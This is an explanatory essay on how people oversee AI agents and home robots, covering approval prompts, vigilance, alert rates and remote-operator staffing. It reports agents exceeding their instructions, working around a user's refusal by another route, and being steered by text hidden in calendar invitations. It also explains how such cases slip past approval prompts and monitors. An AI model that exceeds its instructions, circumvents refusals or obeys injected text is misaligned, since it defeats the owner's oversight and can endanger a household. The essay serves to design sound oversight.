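*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both the agent's choices and the person's, which a system that labels actions one at a time leaves out. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or check. A check has an effect only if the agent asks. Otherwise the action goes ahead, as it would if an assistant acted while its owner was in a meeting.

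In the smart-lock example, a user is hosting a party from 8 pm and wants the assistant to give access to everyone invited by email. Searching the inbox is harmless, but two later steps are risky. The assistant may pick the wrong guests, and because the user gave no end time, it may give guests permanent access. The game sets the chance of harm at 80% for the first step and 75% for the second, with a penalty of 40 points each time. These probabilities came from a language model, not from data on real homes. Completing the task earns 30 points, and each question the person checks deducts 6.

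If the assistant never asks, its expected score is

30 − 0.80 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32

Asking at every step scores about −18, because the total penalty for interruptions exceeds the value of the task. Asking only at the two risky steps scores highest. Overman and Bayati give it about +21, but they seem to use a smaller penalty per question here than in the always-ask case. Subtracting 6 points per question gives a score between 10.5 and 12.6, and the ranking stays the same.

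The paper also proves a guarantee: if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the person does not lose by it. This needs two assumptions. The first is that each side's payoff consists of a shared quantity, Φ, and a remainder that its own choices cannot affect. When the agent switches from asking to acting, the payoffs then change as follows:

change for the agent = ΔΦ

change for the person = ΔΦ + ΔU

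Here U is the person's remainder, which the agent's choices can affect. If the agent does not lose, ΔΦ is zero or more. The second assumption is that ΔU is also zero or more, which means the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The person's total change then cannot be negative.

If the agent and the person have identical payoffs, both assumptions hold, but the guarantee is then true by definition. Such an assistant is difficult to build because it would have to weigh a burglary and a needless interruption exactly as the family does, and an assistant trained only to complete tasks would not. The second assumption fails for an owner who likes frequent questions because they show what the house is doing.

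The researchers also prove a weaker guarantee for payoffs that differ slightly. In one of their simulations, each side's private costs reach at most 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the most the person can lose is

4 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 200

A safety violation in that simulation costs only 50, so this version offers little protection.

In a larger experiment, language models played both the agent and the person on 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payments. After training, the agent asked for approval at about 99% of the risky steps and 4% of the safe ones, which shows that software can learn to ask selectively. But the simulated person never got tired of prompts, and every check prevented the harm under the experiment's rules.

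### When a question is worth asking

Real people sometimes approve a mistake even after being asked. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, q the chance that the person catches it and c the cost of interrupting them. If the system simply acts, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the household pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the person misses the mistake:

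c + p × (1 − q) × L

Asking is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to

p × L × q > c

Suppose an interruption costs the equivalent of €0.10 and a mistake costs €500. If the person catches half the mistakes, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong action exceeds 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If the person catches only 5%, the chance must exceed 0.004, or 1 in 250. This calculation assumes that the person answers in time and never refuses a correct action.

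When q is low, the rule favours acting over asking, but refusing may be better than either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that unlocking the door is wrong, and that refusing a correct request causes €5 worth of trouble:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.10 × €500 = €50.00 |
| Ask someone who catches 50% of mistakes | €0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 × €500 = €25.10 |
| Refuse | 0.90 × €5 = €4.50 |
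| Ask someone who catches 95% of mistakes | €0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 × €500 = €2.60 |

With these figures, asking for approval is better than refusing only if the person catches more than about 91% of mistakes. A maker that uses an approval prompt for every serious risk is therefore assuming that its customers are very attentive.

### How approval becomes a habit

Research on security warnings gives reason to doubt that people always read and understand a request before approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews some of this research. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Two years later, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. But Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that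 the effectiveness of warnings depended strongly on their design.

The best recent figures are for programmers, not households. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding tool approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

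Anthropic therefore measured q more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the €500 loss above, that decline raises the break-even chance of error from about 1 in 850 to 1 in 250. Each needless prompt may make later ones less useful, so c should include that cost.

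The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an owner might be more careful with a request about their own front door. A question about a door is also easier to understand than a programming command. But the owner is not paid to read the question and may be distracted, for example by a crying child. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the result to support making auto mode the default in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

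Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. However, in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, auto mode let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A household assistant could make the same mistake if someone told it to "tidy up the guest codes" and it deleted the carer's.

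Grouping decisions may help people review them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They seem to engage more with a proposal for the whole job, but this doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since they may reject many plans as a matter of taste. For the party, the assistant could show one plan with the guests' names, the door and the hours, instead of asking about each guest.

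Some assistants might learn from past approvals which questions to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, not preference. If an owner hurriedly approved forty requests about the door without reading them, an assistant that treated those approvals as permission would stop asking.

### When the prompt does not show the action

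Even an attentive person cannot judge an action that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorised whatever code the script contained. Similarly, the prompt "Run the Goodnight routine?" wouldn't show that someone had added a step that unlocks the side door.

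The person may also need information beyond the action itself to decide whether to approve it. Unlocking the side door for a parcel is reasonable, but less so if the assistant switched off the camera there an hour ago. The system may also do something other than what the person approved, a problem known as approval laundering. To prevent this, the hub should tie each approval to one exact command, including the device and duration, and request approval again if any part changes.

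Outsiders can also try to influence the assistant. The 2025 paper *Invitation Is All You Need* showed that text hidden in a calendar invitation could make an assistant operate devices in a home. An approval prompt is a weak defence if the same assistant writes it, because hidden text can influence the explanation as well as the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its auto mode reviewer so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A smart-home hub could protect people similarly by building the prompt from the actual command and naming the source of the request, since few owners would agree to unlock a door if they knew the request came from a calendar entry.

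### What a household prompt must say

A usable prompt names the device, the change, how long it will last and where the request came from. It also mentions anything unusual that bears on the decision, and explains what will happen if nobody answers. For a parcel delivery, it might read:

> Unlock the side door for 10 minutes? The parcel rule triggered this request. Nobody is home and the side camera is off. If you don't answer within 2 minutes, the door will stay locked.

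Buttons marked "Unlock" and "Keep locked" are clearer than "Allow" and "Deny". The wording should also be neutral. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission rules, describe the action without recommending approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, and give stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

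Keeping the door locked is a sensible default for a parcel delivery, but it may be dangerous when a smoke alarm sounds. In that case the system should contact every adult at once so that someone has a chance to use their judgement, and the family must set a fixed rule beforehand for what happens if none of them replies within, say, a minute.

A refusal should apply to the purpose of an action as well as the specific command. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. If an owner refuses to let a home assistant open the front door for a visitor, the assistant should not then try to open the garage. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20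 in a session.

### When delay or undo is better

If the assistant asks before acting, the owner has to answer even when the action is right. If it acts, tells the owner and offers an undo button, the owner has to respond only when something is wrong. When one of 100 heating changes is a mistake, the owner makes one correction instead of answering 100 questions.

Let u be the chance that someone notices a mistake and reverses it before it does harm. Ignoring the small cost of reading the notice, the expected loss is p × (1 − u) × L, so undo is better than asking when

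p × L × (q − u) < c

If people catch mistakes at least as often afterwards as beforehand, undo is always better than asking. It can be better even if they catch fewer. Suppose a wrong heating change costs €20 and happens 1% of the time, and people would catch half the mistakes if asked but only 30% afterwards. The left side is then €0.04, less than the €0.10 cost of an interruption, so undo is still better. For a front door with the same error rate and a €500 loss, u may be close to zero because a burglar needs only a moment. The left side is then about €2.50, so the assistant should ask.

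A delay works well for actions that are hard to reverse but not urgent. An assistant can announce that the robot vacuum will start in five minutes, which leaves time to pick up the cables. It can keep deleted camera recordings for 30 days before erasing them. But with a delay, silence counts as consent, so an assistant should still get explicit approval before sending door codes to strangers.

None of these ways of asking for approval suits a robot arm that is already moving towards a child, but the robot can ask before it starts the chore.

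The right choice can also change with the household's routine. Undo works for the heating while people are home to feel the cold. When the family leaves for a week in January, u falls towards zero and the risk of a frozen pipe makes L much larger, so the assistant should ask before turning the heating off.

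## Watching a machine that seldom fails

An approval prompt covers only the actions a machine proposes in advance. A robot with permission to clear the table can still drop a carving knife on the way to the sink, and a heating rule that worked all autumn can fail in January because a sensor's battery has died. Somebody has to notice these failures as they happen, which gets harder as machines improve. An owner will watch a robot that bungles half its chores, but after six months of reliable work most people would leave it unattended.

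Psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with pilots. Attention fades during a long watch, people check a dependable machine less, and someone who has stopped doing a task is slow to resume it. These effects need separate treatment, because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Attention over a long watch

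British airborne radar operators hunting submarines missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step a second. About every two minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report it. Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that some people watched for one or two hours without a break, while others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

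*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. In the later studies it describes, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In Mackworth's experiment, a rest restored performance completely. Warning people to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference, but a telephone message encouraging them to try harder sharply improved performance. The call may have worked more as an interruption than as encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that interruptions and feedback reduced the decline Mackworth found, but urging people to pay attention did not.

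Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. Watchers may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from the background. Or they may want stronger evidence before they report anything, which is reasonable once they have learned how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate also stress that people may stop paying attention for stretches at a time. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite recent studies in which reluctance to report and lapses of attention predicted the decline more consistently than a loss of sensitivity did.

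The right design depends on why the watcher failed to respond. Someone who has doubts but keeps quiet needs an easy way to report them without blame, while someone who has looked away needs an audible alert. Looking away is probably much more common at home, where a person supervising a robot can watch television instead.

### Trust in a machine that keeps working

Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has been reliable so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the system for faults, and they had to catch any it missed.

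*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this research, describes the method in detail. Its 24 participants monitored a system in which 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the software always caught the same number of faults, either 14 or 9. For the other group, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. People in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. Those with constant software caught far fewer, and they still lagged after it shut down for the last 20 minutes.

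Within the constant group, people whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes were not significantly more watchful than people whose software missed two. Consistent performance seems to have made people check less, even when it was consistently poor. This complicates the idea that people pay less attention to better machines, but both versions were far less reliable than a household product has to be. The researchers suspected that complacency would remain a problem at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test this.

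When the 1993 participants had nothing to do except watch for faults, they caught them very efficiently, whatever the software's record. The task differed from Mackworth's, which may explain the apparent conflict with his results. In the 1992 version, faults came often and lasted up to ten seconds, whereas Mackworth's pointer jumped in an instant. Failures that stay visible should also be easier to catch at home. Someone can find a hob that the robot left on ten minutes ago, but will miss the robot's hand passing too close to a child's face unless they are watching when it happens.

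A parent supervising a robot always has other tasks. In the 1992 study, the researchers told people to concentrate on steering and fuel and to supervise the software as well. A family that buys a robot to free up time for other things is in much the same position.

### Taking a task back

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys at five levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to an expert system making every choice. After the system failed, people who had relied on full automation decided more slowly. They had taken in the basic information but understood less of what it meant for the task. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the problem.

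A short break from a task may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people repeatedly did a simulator task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the software for ten, then took it back. They did not perform significantly worse when they returned. But these handovers followed a fixed pattern, so nobody had to work out quickly what had gone wrong.

Suppose an owner at work receives the message "Robot needs help on the stairs" and opens the camera. The picture shows the stairs, but it may not show that the robot is carrying a full laundry basket or that the toddler went down a minute earlier. A useful message would include what the robot was doing, what it is holding and who was last nearby, because the owner has not been following the task and cannot work out what has happened in a few seconds.

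### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that these difficulties follow from how people design automatic systems. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who mainly has to watch for trouble, which people do badly, and take over in unusual conditions. Manual skills fade without use, and operators learn much of what they know about the current situation by controlling it, so they step in with reduced skill and little context just when the task demands more than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

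She was writing about industrial plants, whose owners can send operators to practise on a simulator. Households get no such training. People do not forget how to fold towels or close a door, so they can often finish the chore without the robot, but they lack practice at handling the robot when something goes wrong. They may not know where its stop control is or how to move 30 kg of robot off a staircase. A family whose assistant has run the heating for three winters may also not know how to set the boiler by hand when the assistant fails.

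Bainbridge's argument also applies to alarms. If people use an alarm because they cannot watch a machine reliably, someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

### How people watch robots

Two studies from 2026 used robots instead of dials and gauges. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 staff and doctoral students from an Australian research agency and a university to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had moderate knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

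Novices stepped in earlier than the two more knowledgeable groups, who gave the robot more time to work through problems on its own. With a novice's help, the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it did alone, and some novices made it do worse. The more knowledgeable groups improved on the robot's own performance overall, but in one tunnel, where it had little trouble until near the end, it did better without human help.

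Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group gave only 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing. There were few experts, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four, so the differences may be less certain than the published significance levels imply.

Most owners will be novices, and these results suggest that many will interrupt too soon and feel sure they were right. But the study measured how much ground the robot covered and didn't count injuries avoided. Stopping a robot too early near a toddler loses a few seconds of cleaning, which is worth it if it occasionally prevents a collision. A bad instruction is more worrying than an unnecessary stop, because it can send the robot somewhere worse.

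Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. They would then not have to watch for problems that the robot recognises, but they would still have to watch for those it doesn't, such as when it mistakes a glass table for empty space.

The other study, *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), tracked where 12 untrained people looked as they watched recordings of two robots for eight minutes. The robots did household activities in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person, and each had three camera views. For each activity, the researchers compared the share of glances towards the other robot that it drew with the share of time it took up. Handling objects and doing things with a clear goal drew more glances than their share of the time would predict, while driving about and standing still drew fewer. One participant described getting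 bored when a robot was stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new.

This is a natural way to watch a video, but it could lead people to miss a stationary hazard, such as a delivery robot blocking a dropped kerb or a humanoid that has stopped against a hot radiator. *Attune* did not test whether people missed such hazards. It included no failures for them to catch and had no standard for where they should have looked. Participants also had to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked.

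These experiments also don't show what happens over months at home. Mackworth's longest watch lasted two hours, and the flight-simulator participants spent two hours in total with their software. They also faced failures every few minutes, whereas a good home robot might do something dangerous once a year. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people catch a smaller share of signals when the signals are rare, so people could perform far worse at home, though they could do better in some respects because a family gets to know the machine's habits and cares about the outcome. To find out, researchers would need to stage harmless failures in homes where the robot had already behaved well for months.

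### The arithmetic of alerts

Since people cannot keep watching, a maker may have a detector watch instead and alert them when it finds something. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless checks. If one check in 10,000 involves real danger, then 10,000 checks produce on average:

true alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alerts: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The share of alerts that are real is

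0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

or about one in 106. A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but there are 9,999 harmless checks for every dangerous one.

If the detector checks once a minute, 10,000 checks take about a week, and the owner receives roughly 14 alerts a day. This assumes one dangerous event a week, which no family would tolerate. If dangerous events happened once a year, the same detector would give more than 5,000 false alerts for each one.

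The maker can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence before the detector responds, but the detector will then miss more real events. The table's estimates of this trade-off assume that the detector gives each check a danger score, and that the scores for harmless and dangerous checks follow bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless checks flagged | Dangerous events caught | False alerts per 10,000 checks | Alerts that are real |
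|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 1 in 2.7 |

The strictest setting removes 99% of the false alerts, but it misses 40% of the dangerous events instead of 5%. To remove as many false alerts without missing more dangerous events, the maker would need a better detector. If it flagged only 0.01% of harmless checks and still caught 95% of dangerous events, about half the alerts would be real.

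Even so, the strict setting may protect the household better, depending on how people respond. Suppose an owner looks at one in ten alerts when 14 arrive each day, but at nine in ten when only one or two arrive each week. These are invented figures, but the first is hardly pessimistic for someone who has already seen fifty false alerts. The share of dangerous events that the owner learns about is then

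loose setting: 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 10%

strict setting: 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

A maker can set different thresholds for different responses. A needless two-second pause bothers the owner less than a needless phone alert, so the robot could pause on weak evidence and contact the owner only on strong evidence.

### When nobody is on duty

Control rooms schedule staff so that someone is always there to receive an alert. In a household, an adult might sleep for eight hours and silence their phone for another four at work. If alerts came at random times, only half would reach that person promptly, and a detector that caught 95% of events would produce a timely warning for fewer than half of them. The benefit of a second adult is limited because both usually sleep at the same time, and each may assume that the other has dealt with an alert.

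Phone alerts miss anyone in the house without the app, but a sound from the machine reaches everyone in the room, even someone looking elsewhere. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in laboratory vigilance tasks, people generally detect sounds more accurately and consistently than visual signals.

At night, an alarm must be loud enough to wake people and rare enough that they get up, and smoke alarms depend on both. If a robot vacuum used a similar siren whenever it got stuck under the sofa, the family would soon disable the siren. Makers should therefore reserve such sounds for the few dangers that can't wait until morning.

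### Which remedies could help

One remedy is to send people alerts only when they have a long time budget, as with a freezer door left open or a house that is slowly cooling. A parent who sees the message after a meeting can still do something useful. The detector can also wait for more evidence. If it must flag the problem on two checks in a row, and its errors on the two are independent, false alarms fall from 1% to

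0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

while it still catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the dangerous events. That is much better than the 60% from the strict single check. As with the paired smoke detectors, though, the errors will often share a cause, so the real gain would be smaller. For a robot arm near a child, there is no time for a second check or a message, so the machine has to stop itself and inform the owner afterwards.

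A company could help its paid remote watchers by mixing a few staged failures into the video they see, then telling them which ones they caught. This would give the workers feedback, make failures less rare, and let the company measure how many each worker detects. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals continue to do better after the signals become rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, however, more frequent targets led to more false reports as well as more correct ones, so staged failures may also lead workers to interrupt robots needlessly.

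The tests must be unpredictable too. In *Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns*, a 2024 experiment based on Mackworth's clock, 18 of the 44 participants worked out the pattern behind the unusual movements. A remote worker who learns that the test always comes after lunch will be alert then, so the test won't measure how alert they are at other times.

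Families are unlikely to welcome a robot that fakes emergencies. After several false alerts, the owner might mistake a real emergency for another test. An announced monthly test is more practical, like pressing the button on a smoke alarm. It will show whether the alert wakes anyone and whether they can find the stop control, though it won't keep them watchful from day to day.

Rotation suits paid watchers as well. Since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour rest, a company could change the person at the screen every 20 or 30 minutes. If workers rested for as long as they watched, the company would need two people for each post, or other work for them in between. Two parents could take turns, but few would switch every half-hour, because they bought the machine to save time.

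Rotation does not reduce complacency, because the replacement has the same reasons to trust a robot that has behaved well for months. The replacement may also be slower to take over from the robot, having not seen how the current task began. The two workers therefore need a short overlap, while the one leaving explains what the robot is doing and the robot does not start anything difficult.

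## How many machines one remote worker can supervise

Companies that supervise machines remotely have a strong reason to assign each worker as many as possible. No driverless-taxi business made a profit in 2026, according to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), and each extra car per worker lowers running costs. Makers of home robots will face the same pressure once they have thousands of customers.

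Fan-out is the largest number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. Researchers estimate it from the time a machine can run alone and the time each intervention takes:

fan-out = (time alone + intervention time) / intervention time

If a machine runs alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is (59 + 1) / 1 = 60. If a worker has to steer it throughout, as with NEO in its first public trials, the fan-out is 1.

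A home humanoid would probably fall much nearer to 1 than to 60. Figure's robots failed to complete 44% of their chores in unfamiliar homes. Suppose that a chore takes 20 minutes and that a remote worker needs ten minutes to rescue a failed one. The robot then runs for about 20 / 0.44 ≈ 45 minutes between rescues, which gives

(45 + 10) / 10 = 5.5

For one worker to cover 43 robots, each robot would have to run for seven hours between rescues, which means failing at only about one chore in 21. The chore and rescue times are invented, but they show how much a robot must improve before remote help becomes cheap.

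### Why the safe number is lower

The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that machines need help one at a time and that the worker can start helping instantly. In practice, the worker first has to find out where the machine is and what it was doing. If that takes a minute and helping takes another, the ceiling of 60 drops to (59 + 2) / 2, or about 30.

Several machines can also need help at the same time. The table assumes that each machine runs without help for an average of 59 minutes, then needs a single worker's help for an average of one minute, and that both times vary at random.

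| Machines per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49% | 0.9 minutes |
| 43 | 69% | 1.9 minutes |
| 54 | 85% | 3.8 minutes |
| 60 | 91% | 5.7 minutes |

With 43 machines, for example, the worker completes about 0.695 one-minute jobs per minute, so each machine gets help every 61.9 minutes on average (43 / 0.695). It spends 60 of those minutes running or receiving help and 1.9 waiting. At the supposed ceiling of 60 machines, the average wait is nearly six minutes, even though the worker is idle 9% of the time.

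Companies can shorten these waits by letting any free worker respond to requests from any machine. If 70 workers share 3,000 machines, each still covers 43 on average, but only about one request in 200 has to wait. This works as long as the machines run into trouble independently of one another.

How long a machine can wait for help depends on the hazard it poses. A vacuum stuck under a sofa can wait all evening, but a humanoid stuck on the stairs needs help sooner because it blocks people's way.

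### What the published ratios count

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker, but no worker watches that many. The workers provide remote assistance, which means they give advice when a car requests help. The car continues to control itself and may reject the advice.

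The ratio of 70 workers to 3,000 cars is rough even as a measure of how many cars each worker answers. The 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the emergency services, and the 3,000 presumably include cars that are charging or under repair. Waymo's weekly totals of four million miles and 400,000 rides give a better idea of the work. They come to about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour that a worker is on duty. Seventy people can supply at most 4,200 minutes of help an hour, so the average car must need less than 1.4 minutes an hour. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often its workers intervene, so the true figure is unknown.

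Elektroniktidningen, citing a newsletter that followed the companies' earnings calls, reports that the Chinese company WeRide had 40 cars per remote worker in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and that its competitor Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had only three. A company's average can therefore hide a service that needs many times more help than its others. A robot maker will probably see the same gap when it enters a new country or sells to people with messier homes.

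One person can supervise far fewer machines when the job includes watching them or taking over their movements. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two people looked after twelve robot arms that were learning manipulation tasks. One took control remotely when an arm needed rescuing. The other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and put the objects back in place, which a remote worker could not do in a customer's kitchen. Six robots per person is close to the estimate for the home humanoid above, but these robots were in training, where failures are frequent and useful.

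In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones. The pilots managed five to ten well. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts. Waymo chose to have its workers respond to alerts rather than keep track of the cars, which partly explains its higher ratio of cars to workers.

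The largest number of machines per supervisor comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Two people took turns commanding a fleet of up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles in a mock town. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensor readings of signs of strain such as heart rate and speech. The workload passed the overload threshold in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

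In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the overload typically lasted three to five minutes. The commanders still completed their missions, but an emergency in someone's home could easily begin and end in that time. The figure also measures how long the commanders were strained, not whether they missed hazards. The estimates relied on an older model for visual effort because the commander's headset had no eye tracker.

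The exercise gave the commanders advantages that remote workers for home robots would lack. Both had spent four years helping to develop the system. They sent whole groups of robots on shared tasks and usually let software pick the individual vehicles, while colleagues in the field watched for danger and changed batteries. When one commander had to pick vehicles by hand, the work became overwhelming. Another time, position data arrived at least half a minute late, and the same commander described the team as "flying blind". A remote worker serving a hundred households could seldom give all the robots the same order, because each household would want different chores done.

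Adams still sees the result as a step towards letting one person oversee a hundred or more delivery drones, which companies want but US aviation rules restrict. She thinks one person can supervise many machines mainly because the machines recover from problems by themselves. For instance, the drones in the exercise called in their own replacements when their batteries ran low.

### The San Francisco power cut

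On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go, a precaution the company had introduced when its service was new. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a surge, workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

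At 4 p.m., Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused the service at six, but the messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) suggest that nobody immediately told the mayor. The phone line that emergency crews use to report a blocked road was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

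The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, over 1,500 cars stalled, and people had to retrieve them by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. The figure of 1,500 is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, which puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800. The higher figure may count some cars more than once, or the fleet figure may have been out of date.

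A shortage of workers may not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 70 workers answered one question a minute, together they could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for each of the 7,000 crossings in an hour and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because it leaves out cars that never got across, and some of the workers were serving other cities. Still, it suggests that answers took far longer than a minute or that a large share of the requests came at nearly the same time.

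The law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests can also make delays spiral beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so freeing one might require moving another first, which is difficult if the software handles every car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

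The phone network may have failed as well. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that cars lost contact with the company when the 5G signal failed, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. This matters because adding workers doesn't help a car that can't send them requests.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer checks. It also said it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But at the hearing, its representatives would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

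### How a surge overwhelms a shared pool

An invented example shows why a comfortable staffing level can fail so quickly. Suppose 3,000 machines each ask for one minute of help an hour. On average, they keep

3,000 × 1/60 = 50

workers busy, so a staff of 70 has 20 to spare. Then something goes wrong in one city, and 1,000 of the machines start asking every ten minutes. The company now needs

1,000 × 1/10 + 2,000 × 1/60 ≈ 133

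workers. With only 70, the queue grows by about 63 requests in the first minute.

It doesn't grow forever, because a machine that is waiting makes no new requests. If workers answer in order of arrival, the queue levels off when the average wait reaches about 13.4 minutes:

1,000 / (10 + 13.4) + 2,000 / (60 + 13.4) ≈ 70

By then, about 940 machines are stopped at any moment. About 365 of them are in places where nothing has gone wrong, but they have to wait because they share the same workers. Pooling workers made ordinary waits very short, but in a surge it spreads one city's delays to the others.

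This is still optimistic, because a worker needs longer to deal with a jammed junction than an empty road. If every answer took two minutes, the wait would settle at about 49 minutes instead of 13.

### Why home robots could face the same surge

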